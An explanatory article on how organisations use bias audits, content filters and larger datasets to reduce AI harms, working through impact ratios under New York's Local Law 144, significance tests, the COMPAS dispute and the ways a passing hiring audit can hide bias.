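# Bias audits, content filters and larger datasets: how organisations use them to reduce AI risk, and which harms they miss

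## The three measures and the harms they are meant to prevent

Organisations commonly try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from harming people by using bias audits, content filters and larger datasets. In a bias audit, someone checks whether a system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people and reports the results as statistics. A content filter is software that blocks, removes or flags harmful text or images while a system is in use. Enlarging a dataset means adding examples before a model is trained on it, usually examples of people who are underrepresented in the existing data. A hospital, bank or chatbot company may use one or all of these measures, which apply at different stages of building and running a system and address different harms.

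### From data to decision

A hospital may want to predict which discharged patients will soon be readmitted, so that nurses can phone them and offer extra care. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, lists identifying high-risk outpatients as one of the two most common uses of predictive AI in American hospitals. The brief uses "predictive AI" to mean software that classifies individuals or gives each one a risk score.

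The hospital has records of past patients. Each record holds some inputs (age, diagnoses, earlier admissions) and an outcome, which is whether the patient came back within three months. A training program starts with an arbitrary formula, compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the numbers in the formula to make the predictions more accurate. It repeats this many times, and the finished formula is the model. The program keeps any pattern in the records that helps predict the outcome, including patterns no doctor would have chosen, without anyone writing a rule about which patients are in danger.

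One of the simplest such formulas is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the patient returns, the x's are the inputs, and training sets the starting value b and the weights w. Suppose b is −3, each admission in the past year adds 0.8, and there are no other inputs. A patient with two admissions gets −3 + 1.6 = −1.4, which is a probability of about 0.20. A patient with four gets 0.2, which is a probability of about 0.55. Large models have billions of adjustable numbers instead of two, but training them also involves guessing, comparing and adjusting.

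That probability is the patient's score. To decide whom to call, the hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which the system flags a patient. The textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* gives 0.5 as a common choice. At that threshold, the patient who had four admissions gets a call and the other does not. If the nurses have time for only 23 calls, the hospital can instead rank everyone by score and call the top 23, which makes the 23rd patient's score the threshold. Either way, the threshold comes from people's decisions and budgets rather than from the data.

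A chatbot learns in a similar way from a different task. It trains on text, and for most of its training it guesses the next word or piece of a word. Its output is text rather than a score about a person, so there is no obvious place for a threshold. A content filter adds a threshold. The filter is often a second model that scores a message for harmfulness and blocks it if the score is above some level. If this second model is itself a language model, it is called a guard model.

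Dataset work comes earliest on this path. If the hospital holds 50,000 records from city patients and 900 from rural clinics, training can reduce the model's overall error by fitting the city patients well and largely neglecting the rural ones. Adding rural records changes what the model learns. A bias audit measures the model's behaviour without changing the model. The hospital can run one before launch, on old records held back from training, or later, on the calls that the nurses actually made. Content filters work while the system is running, with one checking what users send in and another checking what the model is about to send out. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both types and also lists dataset filtering among widely used safeguards. Dataset filtering belongs with the dataset work, despite the similar name, because it removes material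 before the model learns from it.

### Right and wrong decisions in 100 cases

Suppose the hospital tests its model on the records of 100 past patients whom no nurse phoned. It knows what happened to these patients, so it can compare the model's predictions with the actual outcomes. The figures are invented.

| | Came back | Did not come back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 15 (correct) | 8 (false positives) | 23 |
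| Model does not flag the patient | 5 (false negatives) | 72 (correct) | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, here 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the system wrongly flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of positive cases that it misses, here 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. People often overlook that the two error rates have different denominators. The model is right about 87 of the 100 patients, but a model that never flagged anybody would be right about 80.

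Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the hospital lowers it, the model might catch 18 of the 20 returning patients instead of 15, but wrongly flag 24 of the others instead of 8. The false negative rate falls to 10 per cent and the false positive rate rises to 30 per cent. Only a model whose scores perfectly separated the two groups could avoid this trade-off.

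Which mistake is worse depends on the use. Here a false positive takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, while a false negative may leave a sick person without help. *From Probabilities to Classification*, another textbook chapter, gives the opposite case of email filtering, where the more annoying error is a false positive that sends an important message to the spam folder. When a lender flags likely defaulters, a false positive means that someone who would have repaid gets no loan.

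Base rates matter a great deal for filters, because most messages to most systems are harmless. Suppose the hospital also runs a chatbot, with a filter that has the error rates in the table. Of 1,000 messages, 20 are harmful. The filter catches 15 of them, as before, but it also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones, or 10 per cent. About 13 per cent of the 113 flagged messages are therefore harmful. Among the patients, 15 of the 23 flags were right, or 65 per cent, because the base rate was higher.

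To audit the hospital's model for bias, an auditor would fill in the table once for each group of patients and compare the results. Some audits need only the totals on the right, which the auditor uses to calculate each group's impact ratio. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

The table's column headings also may not measure what the hospital wants to know. The hospital wants to find people who need care, but it records who came back, so someone who fell ill again but could not get to the hospital counts as a patient who did not return. Readmission is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Medical spending is a well-known proxy for medical need, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, names it among the historical proxies in models that underdiagnose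 disease. Inputs can also be proxies. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode carries a good deal of information about race, so a model trained without data on race can still learn racial patterns from postcodes.

### Four kinds of harm

People use the phrase "algorithmic bias" for different kinds of harm. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms in them into five types: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, adopts this scheme and warns that a vague umbrella term can hide who bears the consequences. Four kinds of harm are enough to discuss the three measures here, and the first three come from Shelby and colleagues' list.

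Harms of allocation occur when a system withholds something people need or want, such as a job, a loan, a flat or a welfare benefit. Shelby and colleagues divide them into lost opportunities and lost money. Their examples include housing adverts targeted by race and pricing algorithms that systematically show people different prices for the same product. The hospital's patients could also suffer this kind of harm if the model excluded one group from the extra care more often than that group's health warranted.

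Harms of representation concern how a system portrays people, or whether it portrays them at all. In 2013 the researcher Latanya Sweeney reported that online adverts containing the word "arrest" came up more often in searches for first names that suggested a Black person, which is demeaning. Other people are erased, like one woman in the literature that Shelby and colleagues reviewed, who kept searching for lesbian weddings and getting pictures of straight ones. Both harms damage a group's standing and its members' sense of belonging, even if nobody is refused anything.

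Unequal quality of service means that everyone gets the product but it works worse for some people. Raman and colleagues give the examples of melanoma detectors that are more accurate on lighter skin and speech recognition that performs worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. They also show how poor service can turn into a harm in how justice is allocated. If a court relies on automatic transcription, the errors enter the official record and may affect the judgment.

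The fourth kind covers dangerous and abusive content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the use of AI to produce material for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. They say these harms are well documented, but systematic data on how common they are remain limited. They also report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This kind includes harms from both Shelby and colleagues' interpersonal and societal types. Unlike in the other three kinds, the victim may never have used the system or been the subject of one of its decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a March 2025 case in which fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans,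 mostly older women, that he was talking to them privately, and some of them sent money.

Organisations use bias audits mainly to prevent harms of allocation, since acceptances and refusals are easy to count by group. An audit that compares error rates can also reveal unequal quality of service. Organisations use larger datasets chiefly to correct that inequality. If the melanoma detector was trained on few pictures of dark skin, for example, the obvious remedy is to find more. They also add data to reduce erasure, for much the same reason. They use content filters to block dangerous and abusive material and to prevent the cruder harms of representation, such as slurs.

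Some harms do not correspond to a single measure. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic language and praise for Hitler, which was both abusive content and a harm of representation. Stereotypes fit none of the measures neatly, because a stereotype can be politely worded and deprive nobody of a job. Auditors of language models have had to devise separate tests for them.

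### How many organisations use them, and why

Adoption figures vary widely, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. Chang and colleagues found that 74 per cent of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated it for bias. This included 57 per cent that had evaluated all or most of their models and 17 per cent that had evaluated only some or a few. Another 21 per cent said they did not know, although the respondent was typically the hospital's chief information officer.

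Outside medicine the numbers are lower. Fifth Quadrant's government-sponsored *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 Australian organisations that were using or introducing AI. It found that 41 per cent had reviewed their training data and algorithms for possible bias and 34 per cent had selected fairness metrics. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* describes a later round, in which 32 per cent of nearly 250 organisations that chose to assess themselves had reviewed their data and algorithms.

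A broader survey suggests that fairness is not a major concern for most organisations. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026, and Stanford HAI published the breakdown by type of risk. Thirty per cent considered equity and fairness a relevant risk and 22 per cent were actively mitigating it, down from 34 and 29 per cent a year earlier. By comparison, 74 per cent considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 71 per cent were actively mitigating it. The survey had no respondents from China.

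Organisations' use of content filters and larger datasets is harder to count. For instance, neither is among the 45 practices in the Australian index, many of which concern committees, guidelines and documentation.

All three measures appeal to organisations partly because they provide something to show others. An audit, for example, produces a number that boards, regulators and investors know how to use. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) lists bias and fairness assessments among the things that investors in its company-data initiative examine during due diligence. Regulation also encourages such measures. In the McKinsey survey, 43 per cent of organisations named the EU's AI Act as an influence on how they handle these matters.

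Work on a dataset produces a count of records and documentation. The most common of the 45 practices in the Australian index, at 49 per cent, was keeping full documentation of how the organisation had developed its AI, including its data sources. Organisations can buy content filters ready-made. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared filters from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI with others, including one from their own employer, Enkrypt AI. A company with no machine-learning engineers can put one of these filters in front of its chatbot and name it in client contracts.

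## How a bias audit turns decisions into numbers

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rule that sets out what auditors must compute. A state audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The calculations are still a good introduction to auditing because DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) works through them using invented applicants. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide what to count and what the result means.

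### The decision, the groups and the period

An auditor first has to identify which decision to count. Suppose software picks half of the CVs an employer receives, a recruiter interviews some of those people, and a manager hires twelve. Each step has its own selection rates, and an audit of the software covers only the first step. Even when a person makes the final choice, the city requires an audit if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight, and never lets the score overrule other conclusions, needs no audit.

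The auditor also has to decide which employers' applicants to combine. Several employers may share one audit of a tool, based on their combined records. An employer can rely on the shared audit if it contributed records or has never used the tool. Combining records gives the auditor more people to count, but it also mixes different jobs.

DCWP took its demographic categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger private employers report their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The categories cover two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups. The auditor must compare the sexes, the racial and ethnic groups, and all 14 combinations of the two. Applicants usually supply this information themselves, though they can decline. The auditor excludes anyone whose category is unknown and reports how many people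 were excluded.

DCWP's definition refers to the categories employers must report on the EEO-1 but doesn't list them. The EEOC (2026) has proposed a rule that would abolish the form, so the city might have to write its own list.

Auditors must normally use records of the tool's real use, which DCWP calls historical data. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where they came from. The rule doesn't define "statistically significant". Using records from a longer period brings in more applicants, but if the vendor changed the model during that period, the audit averages results from two different models.

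### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that picks people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number selected by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get its impact ratio.

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

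The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines on employee selection. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so it passes. If one fewer woman had advanced, 39 in total, the ratio would have been 0.78 and would have failed. It would be odd for a finding of discrimination to depend on one person, and the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it may violate others.

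One of those others is Title VII, the main federal statute against employment discrimination. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. So a low ratio can support a claim that the employer may still defeat. The EEOC now plans to rescind its guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII or the city's formulas, which DCWP wrote into its own rule.

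DCWP's invented example concerns a tool that screens CVs from 2,571 applicants. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| All women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
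| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The first two rows compare the sexes with each other. The other four compare combined groups with white men, the group the tool selects most often of the 14. An auditor who looked only at sex would see almost no gap, because the high selection rate for white men and the low rate for Black men partly cancel out in the men's total.

Of the 14 combined groups, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. There are 17 of them, and if the tool had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. To allow for this, the rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate.

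When a tool lets most people through, the gap between groups can also look small or large depending on whether the auditor compares selection rates or rejection rates. If the tool advances 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the impact ratio, which compares selection rates, is 0.92, close to parity. But the tool rejects 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, five times the rate.

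### Tools that score

Some tools score every applicant but leave the selection to the employer. These tools have no selection rate, so DCWP has the auditor find the median score of the whole sample and calculate each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

In the department's example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Among the men, 54.3 per cent score above the median, compared with 44.7 per cent of the women, so the women's ratio is 0.82. Among the racial categories, Hispanic applicants have the highest scoring rate, at 64.2 per cent, and white applicants have the lowest, at 37.5 per cent, so the ratio for white applicants is 0.58.

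The department's first draft compared groups' average scores, and a later version used the share of each group scoring above the median instead. A ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 60 and 40 points, the ratio is 40 / 60, or 0.67. Adding 100 points to everybody's score raises it to 140 / 160, or 0.88, although no applicant has moved ahead of any other. The share of each group above the median stays the same.

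The median may be unrelated to the employer's threshold. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, the audit counts everyone between the median and the top tenth as a success, though none of them gets an interview.

### Could the gap be luck?

Fifty men and 40 women might advance even if the tool treated both sexes alike, just as a fair coin seldom gives exactly 50 heads in 100 throws. Auditors use a significance test to judge how easily chance could produce a gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a common one, the two-sample z-test:

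p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator of the second formula is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce, so z is the observed gap as a multiple of that typical gap. By convention, a z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only about one time in 20.

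For the 100 men and 100 women, p̂ is 0.45 and the typical chance gap is about 0.07. The observed gap is 0.10, so z is 1.42, which falls short. With more applicants and the same rates, the result changes:

| Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.8 | 1.42 | No |
| 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.8 | 2.01 | Yes |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.8 | 4.49 | Yes |

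A large gap in selection rates at a small employer can therefore prove little. With 20,000 applicants in each group, even selection rates of 50 and 49 per cent differ by a statistically significant amount, although the impact ratio is 0.98. This is a good reason to ask for both the impact ratio and a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

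Applied to the CV-screening table, the double test finds no adverse impact in either of the rows that look worst. Native American women have a ratio of 0.79, but their z is only 0.89. Black men have a z of 2.45, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but their ratio of 0.81 is just above the line. I would not put much weight on that second z, though

, because the table contains 13 comparisons with white men, and one such result by luck would be no great surprise.

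Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by pymetrics, a company whose software judges applicants by how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. That pooled ratio would have given nobody a reason to look further, but federal guidelines apply to each job separately. When the researchers tested each position, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of the 772 with enough data, or 17.6 per cent. Because running many tests produces some false alarms, they then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test to limit the share of false alarms among the findings. This reduced the figure to 10.6 per cent of positions.

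### Measures that use the true outcome

Selection rates do not measure whether the decisions were right. In hiring this is partly an advantage, because an auditor can calculate them without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done the job. Local Law 144 requires no measure of error. When the outcome becomes known, as with the hospital's readmissions, an auditor can check whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

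In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders sort the usual measures into those that compare outcomes, those that compare errors and those that concern calibration. Impact ratios compare outcomes. To compare errors, the auditor calculates the false positive and false negative rates for each group. If the false positive rates are equal, patients who would have stayed well are equally likely to get a needless call, whichever group they belong to. If the false negative rates are equal, patients who will fall ill again are equally likely to be overlooked, whichever group they belong to. Some auditors require both rates to be equal across groups, a standard called equalised odds.

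If the model is calibrated for both groups, about 70 per cent of the patients in each group who score 0.7 come back. For a flag without a score, the nearest equivalent is an equal positive predictive value (PPV) for both groups. PPV is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be positive, and it was 65 per cent in the hospital's table.

A system usually cannot have all of these properties at once, though each sounds like something a fair system should have. A dispute in 2016 made this widely known.

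### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a system for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, sold it to courts and other agencies in several US states, and judges saw its scores, which run from 1 to 10, when deciding on bail and sometimes on sentences. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and checked which of the 7,000 the police arrested again within two years.

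| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were arrested again, it had given low scores to white people much more often than to Black people. Its mistakes therefore tended to hurt Black defendants and favour white ones.

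Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, pointed to the last row in their reply that summer. A judge who sees a high score needs to know how far to trust it. In both groups, roughly six in ten of the people COMPAS flagged were rearrested. If anything, a flag was slightly more reliable for Black defendants. On this view, ProPublica had grouped defendants by whether they were later rearrested, which no judge could have known at the time.

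Neither side had its sums wrong. Both sets of percentages come from the same counts.

### Why the measures conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained the conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) with an identity that holds for any group and any system that flags people:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. The identity follows from counting. Suppose a group has 1,000 people and a base rate of 0.5, so 500 are positive. With a false negative rate of 0.3, the system catches 350 of them. If its PPV is 0.7, those 350 are 70 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. The group has 500 negative people, so the false positive rate is 150 / 500, or 0.30.

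Now take a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.3, and keep the PPV and the false negative rate the same:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive people | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Negative people | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The gap between 0.30 and 0.13 follows from the base rates once the other two quantities are equal. The designer can remove it only by creating a gap somewhere else. If the system also wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the negative people in the second group, it would make 210 wrong flags there and 210 right ones. Both error rates would then match across the groups, but flags would be right 70 per cent of the time in the first group and 50 per cent in the second.

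Most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found in Broward County would have remained even if COMPAS had had a PPV of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both races. With the actual base rates, the identity still gives false positive rates of 0.44 for Black defendants and 0.27 for white ones.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result that concerns the scores themselves and so does not depend on a threshold. They required the scores to be calibrated in each group, and both groups to have the same average score among negative people and the same average score among positive people.

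The core of the proof is that in a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If x is the average score of the negative people and y is that of the positive people, then p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). In a group with a base rate of 0.5, this means x = 1 − y. In a group with a base rate of 0.3, it means 0.7x = 0.3(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the model never makes a mistake. An imperfect model can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate fairness helps little, because all three conditions can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

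### Choosing which mistake matters

An auditor usually cannot require a tool to meet every fairness measure, so choosing one means deciding which mistakes matter most. A false positive may mean weeks in jail for a defendant who would never have reoffended, even if the flag is equally reliable for both races. This is a strong argument for ProPublica's measure. But if a score of 7 meant different risks for Black and white defendants, a judge who knew this would have to interpret scores by race, which is a strong argument for Northpointe's measure.

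What happens to the people flagged often determines which error rate an auditor should compare first. The hospital flags people to give them help, so the serious mistake is to miss someone who needs it, and the auditor has good reason to start with false negative rates. The researchers who built Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit, published a decision tree that directs auditors to false positives when the planned action punishes people and to false negatives when it assists them.

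The auditor also has to trust the outcome data. COMPAS was tested on arrests, which are a proxy for crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the "correct" flags in the table are correct only because of the policing, and the base rates, error rates and PPV are all wrong. Selection rates avoid this problem because they need no outcome data. But an auditor who relies on them treats every difference between groups as suspect, including differences that bear on the decision. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe a compromise for lending, in which the auditor compares approval rates among people of similar financial means. This works only if the auditor accepts a difference in financial means as a legitimate reason for refusing a loan.

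Giving each group its own threshold can equalise the false positive rates or the selection rates, but two people with the same score could then get different decisions because of their race or sex. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on that basis, so an auditor who finds unequal rates in a hiring tool cannot simply recommend separate thresholds.

Auditors can most easily defend their choice of measure when the law requires it, as in New York. Where no law does, they can write down which mistake they consider worse, and why, before they see any results, and then publish the other measures too. Galdon Clavell and colleagues go further and argue that the standard measures are meaningless without information on the population and how the system was built. Two of the three work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits of that kind, but their demonstration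 that different measures lead to different verdicts on a single public dataset is hard to dismiss.

An auditor who chooses a measure of bias after seeing the results can pick one that makes the system look fair. Gerchick and colleagues discuss this risk as "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who try one statistical test after another until they get a significant result. Local Law 144 reduces the risk by fixing the formula, but the auditor and the employer still have some say over which employers' records to pool and how far back to go.

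## What a passing audit can hide

By November 2024, employers, vendors and auditors had published at least 116 audits under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding them, because they could find no official list and some organisations had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They collected 44 reports, some covering several tools or jobs, and combined all the selection rates and impact ratios into one dataset.

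In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. Both findings can hold because one audit can contain 23 ratios (for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations), and a few low ones can be spread over many audits. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found appeared when the auditor broke the figures down by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

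The law sets no pass mark, but some auditors award passes anyway. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Data from somewhere else

Sixteen per cent of the reports relied on test data instead of real records. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. These scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough invented applicants about half of every group will score above the median, and every impact ratio will be close to 1. An auditor could get that result for any tool, including a badly biased one.

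Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but not necessarily the employer's own. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software, and some of the results were identical. Gerchick and colleagues think these reports probably share the same underlying analyses. The law permits this. But employers set their own thresholds, and a tool that treats two groups alike at one employer's threshold may not at another's. Applicants reading an audit often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company they were applying to. In 62 per cent of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job.

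### Applicants who leave the question blank

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The published ratio covers only applicants who gave this information.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing answers could move a ratio. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no label. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected all of them and highest when it selected all of them:

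s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Dividing both ends by the top group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selected 90 of a group's 200 known applicants, a rate of 0.45, and the top group's rate is 0.5. The auditor reports a ratio of 0.90. If another 100 of the group's applicants have no group label, the group's true rate could be as low as 90 / 300, or 0.30, and as high as 190 / 300, or 0.63. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.60, a serious gap against the group, to 1.27, a sizeable gap in its favour.

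Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unlabelled applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that these applicants divide between the groups in the same proportions as the labelled ones. If the example has two groups of 200, each would include 50 of the 100 unlabelled applicants.

The auditor can also narrow the range without guessing anyone's race, because the employer knows what the tool decided about the unlabelled people. If the tool selected 48 of the 100, it can't have rejected them all. In the worst case, the 52 people it rejected all belong to the group and the 48 it selected do not.

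| What the auditor assumes about the 100 unlabelled people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Half belong to the group | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Any number belong to it, and the tool selected 48 of the 100 | 0.71 | 1.11 |

Where audits disclosed enough to do the calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unlabelled applicants came from one group, and 28 per cent under the milder assumption. Both figures include ratios that were already below 0.8. The 28 per cent figure is more believable, but it also rests on a guess, since people who fear discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the number of unlabelled applicants but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require both.

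### Gaps that cancel out

Even complete data can hide a gap if the auditor adds different jobs together. Suppose an employer uses one vendor's software for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 (for Y) | 4.45 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 0.59 (for X) | 3.97 |
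| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 0.98 (for Y) | 0.20 |

The software fails the four-fifths rule badly for each job, and chance is very unlikely to explain either gap. When the two jobs are pooled, the groups' selection rates look almost identical. But a member of group Y who was rejected for job A gains nothing when the software favours other members of group Y for job B.

Pooling results across jobs can also produce a gap between groups when no single job has one. Imagine one job that takes 80 per cent of applicants from both groups and another that takes 20 per cent from both. If 90 of 100 people in group X apply for the first job and 10 for the second, while group Y does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 74 per cent for X and 26 per cent for Y. An auditor who wants to know what the software did has to look at each job separately.

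pymetrics, the company that screens applicants with online games, had published a pooled analysis of its own software and found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the company's 4.2 million applications. The ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants was the lowest, and Asian and Hispanic applicants came closer to the White rate, so all these groups pass.

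But 82 positions, or 10.6 per cent of the 772 where enough applicants had stated their race, showed adverse impact on Black applicants even after correcting for the number of tests run. These positions received 25.9 per cent of applications from Black applicants, nearly 40,000, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), wrongly gives 26 per cent as the share of applicants rather than applications.

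Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3 per cent of the positions with enough data, and 14.7 per cent of their applications went to those positions. If the software had recommended both groups at the top group's rate in the positions that failed, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Grouping the jobs into broad occupations still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues think their totals are too low, because about 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race and they had to skip positions where fewer than 30 people did.

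Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HCAMag that employers should contractually require vendors to report selection rates by position and demographic group (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Vendors should have little trouble doing this, since they already hold the records.

Staff at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency in Spain, use a vendor's software to search a database of jobseekers and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.4 per cent of women and 9.5 per cent of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76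 for full-time jobs, while women did slightly better than men for part-time jobs.

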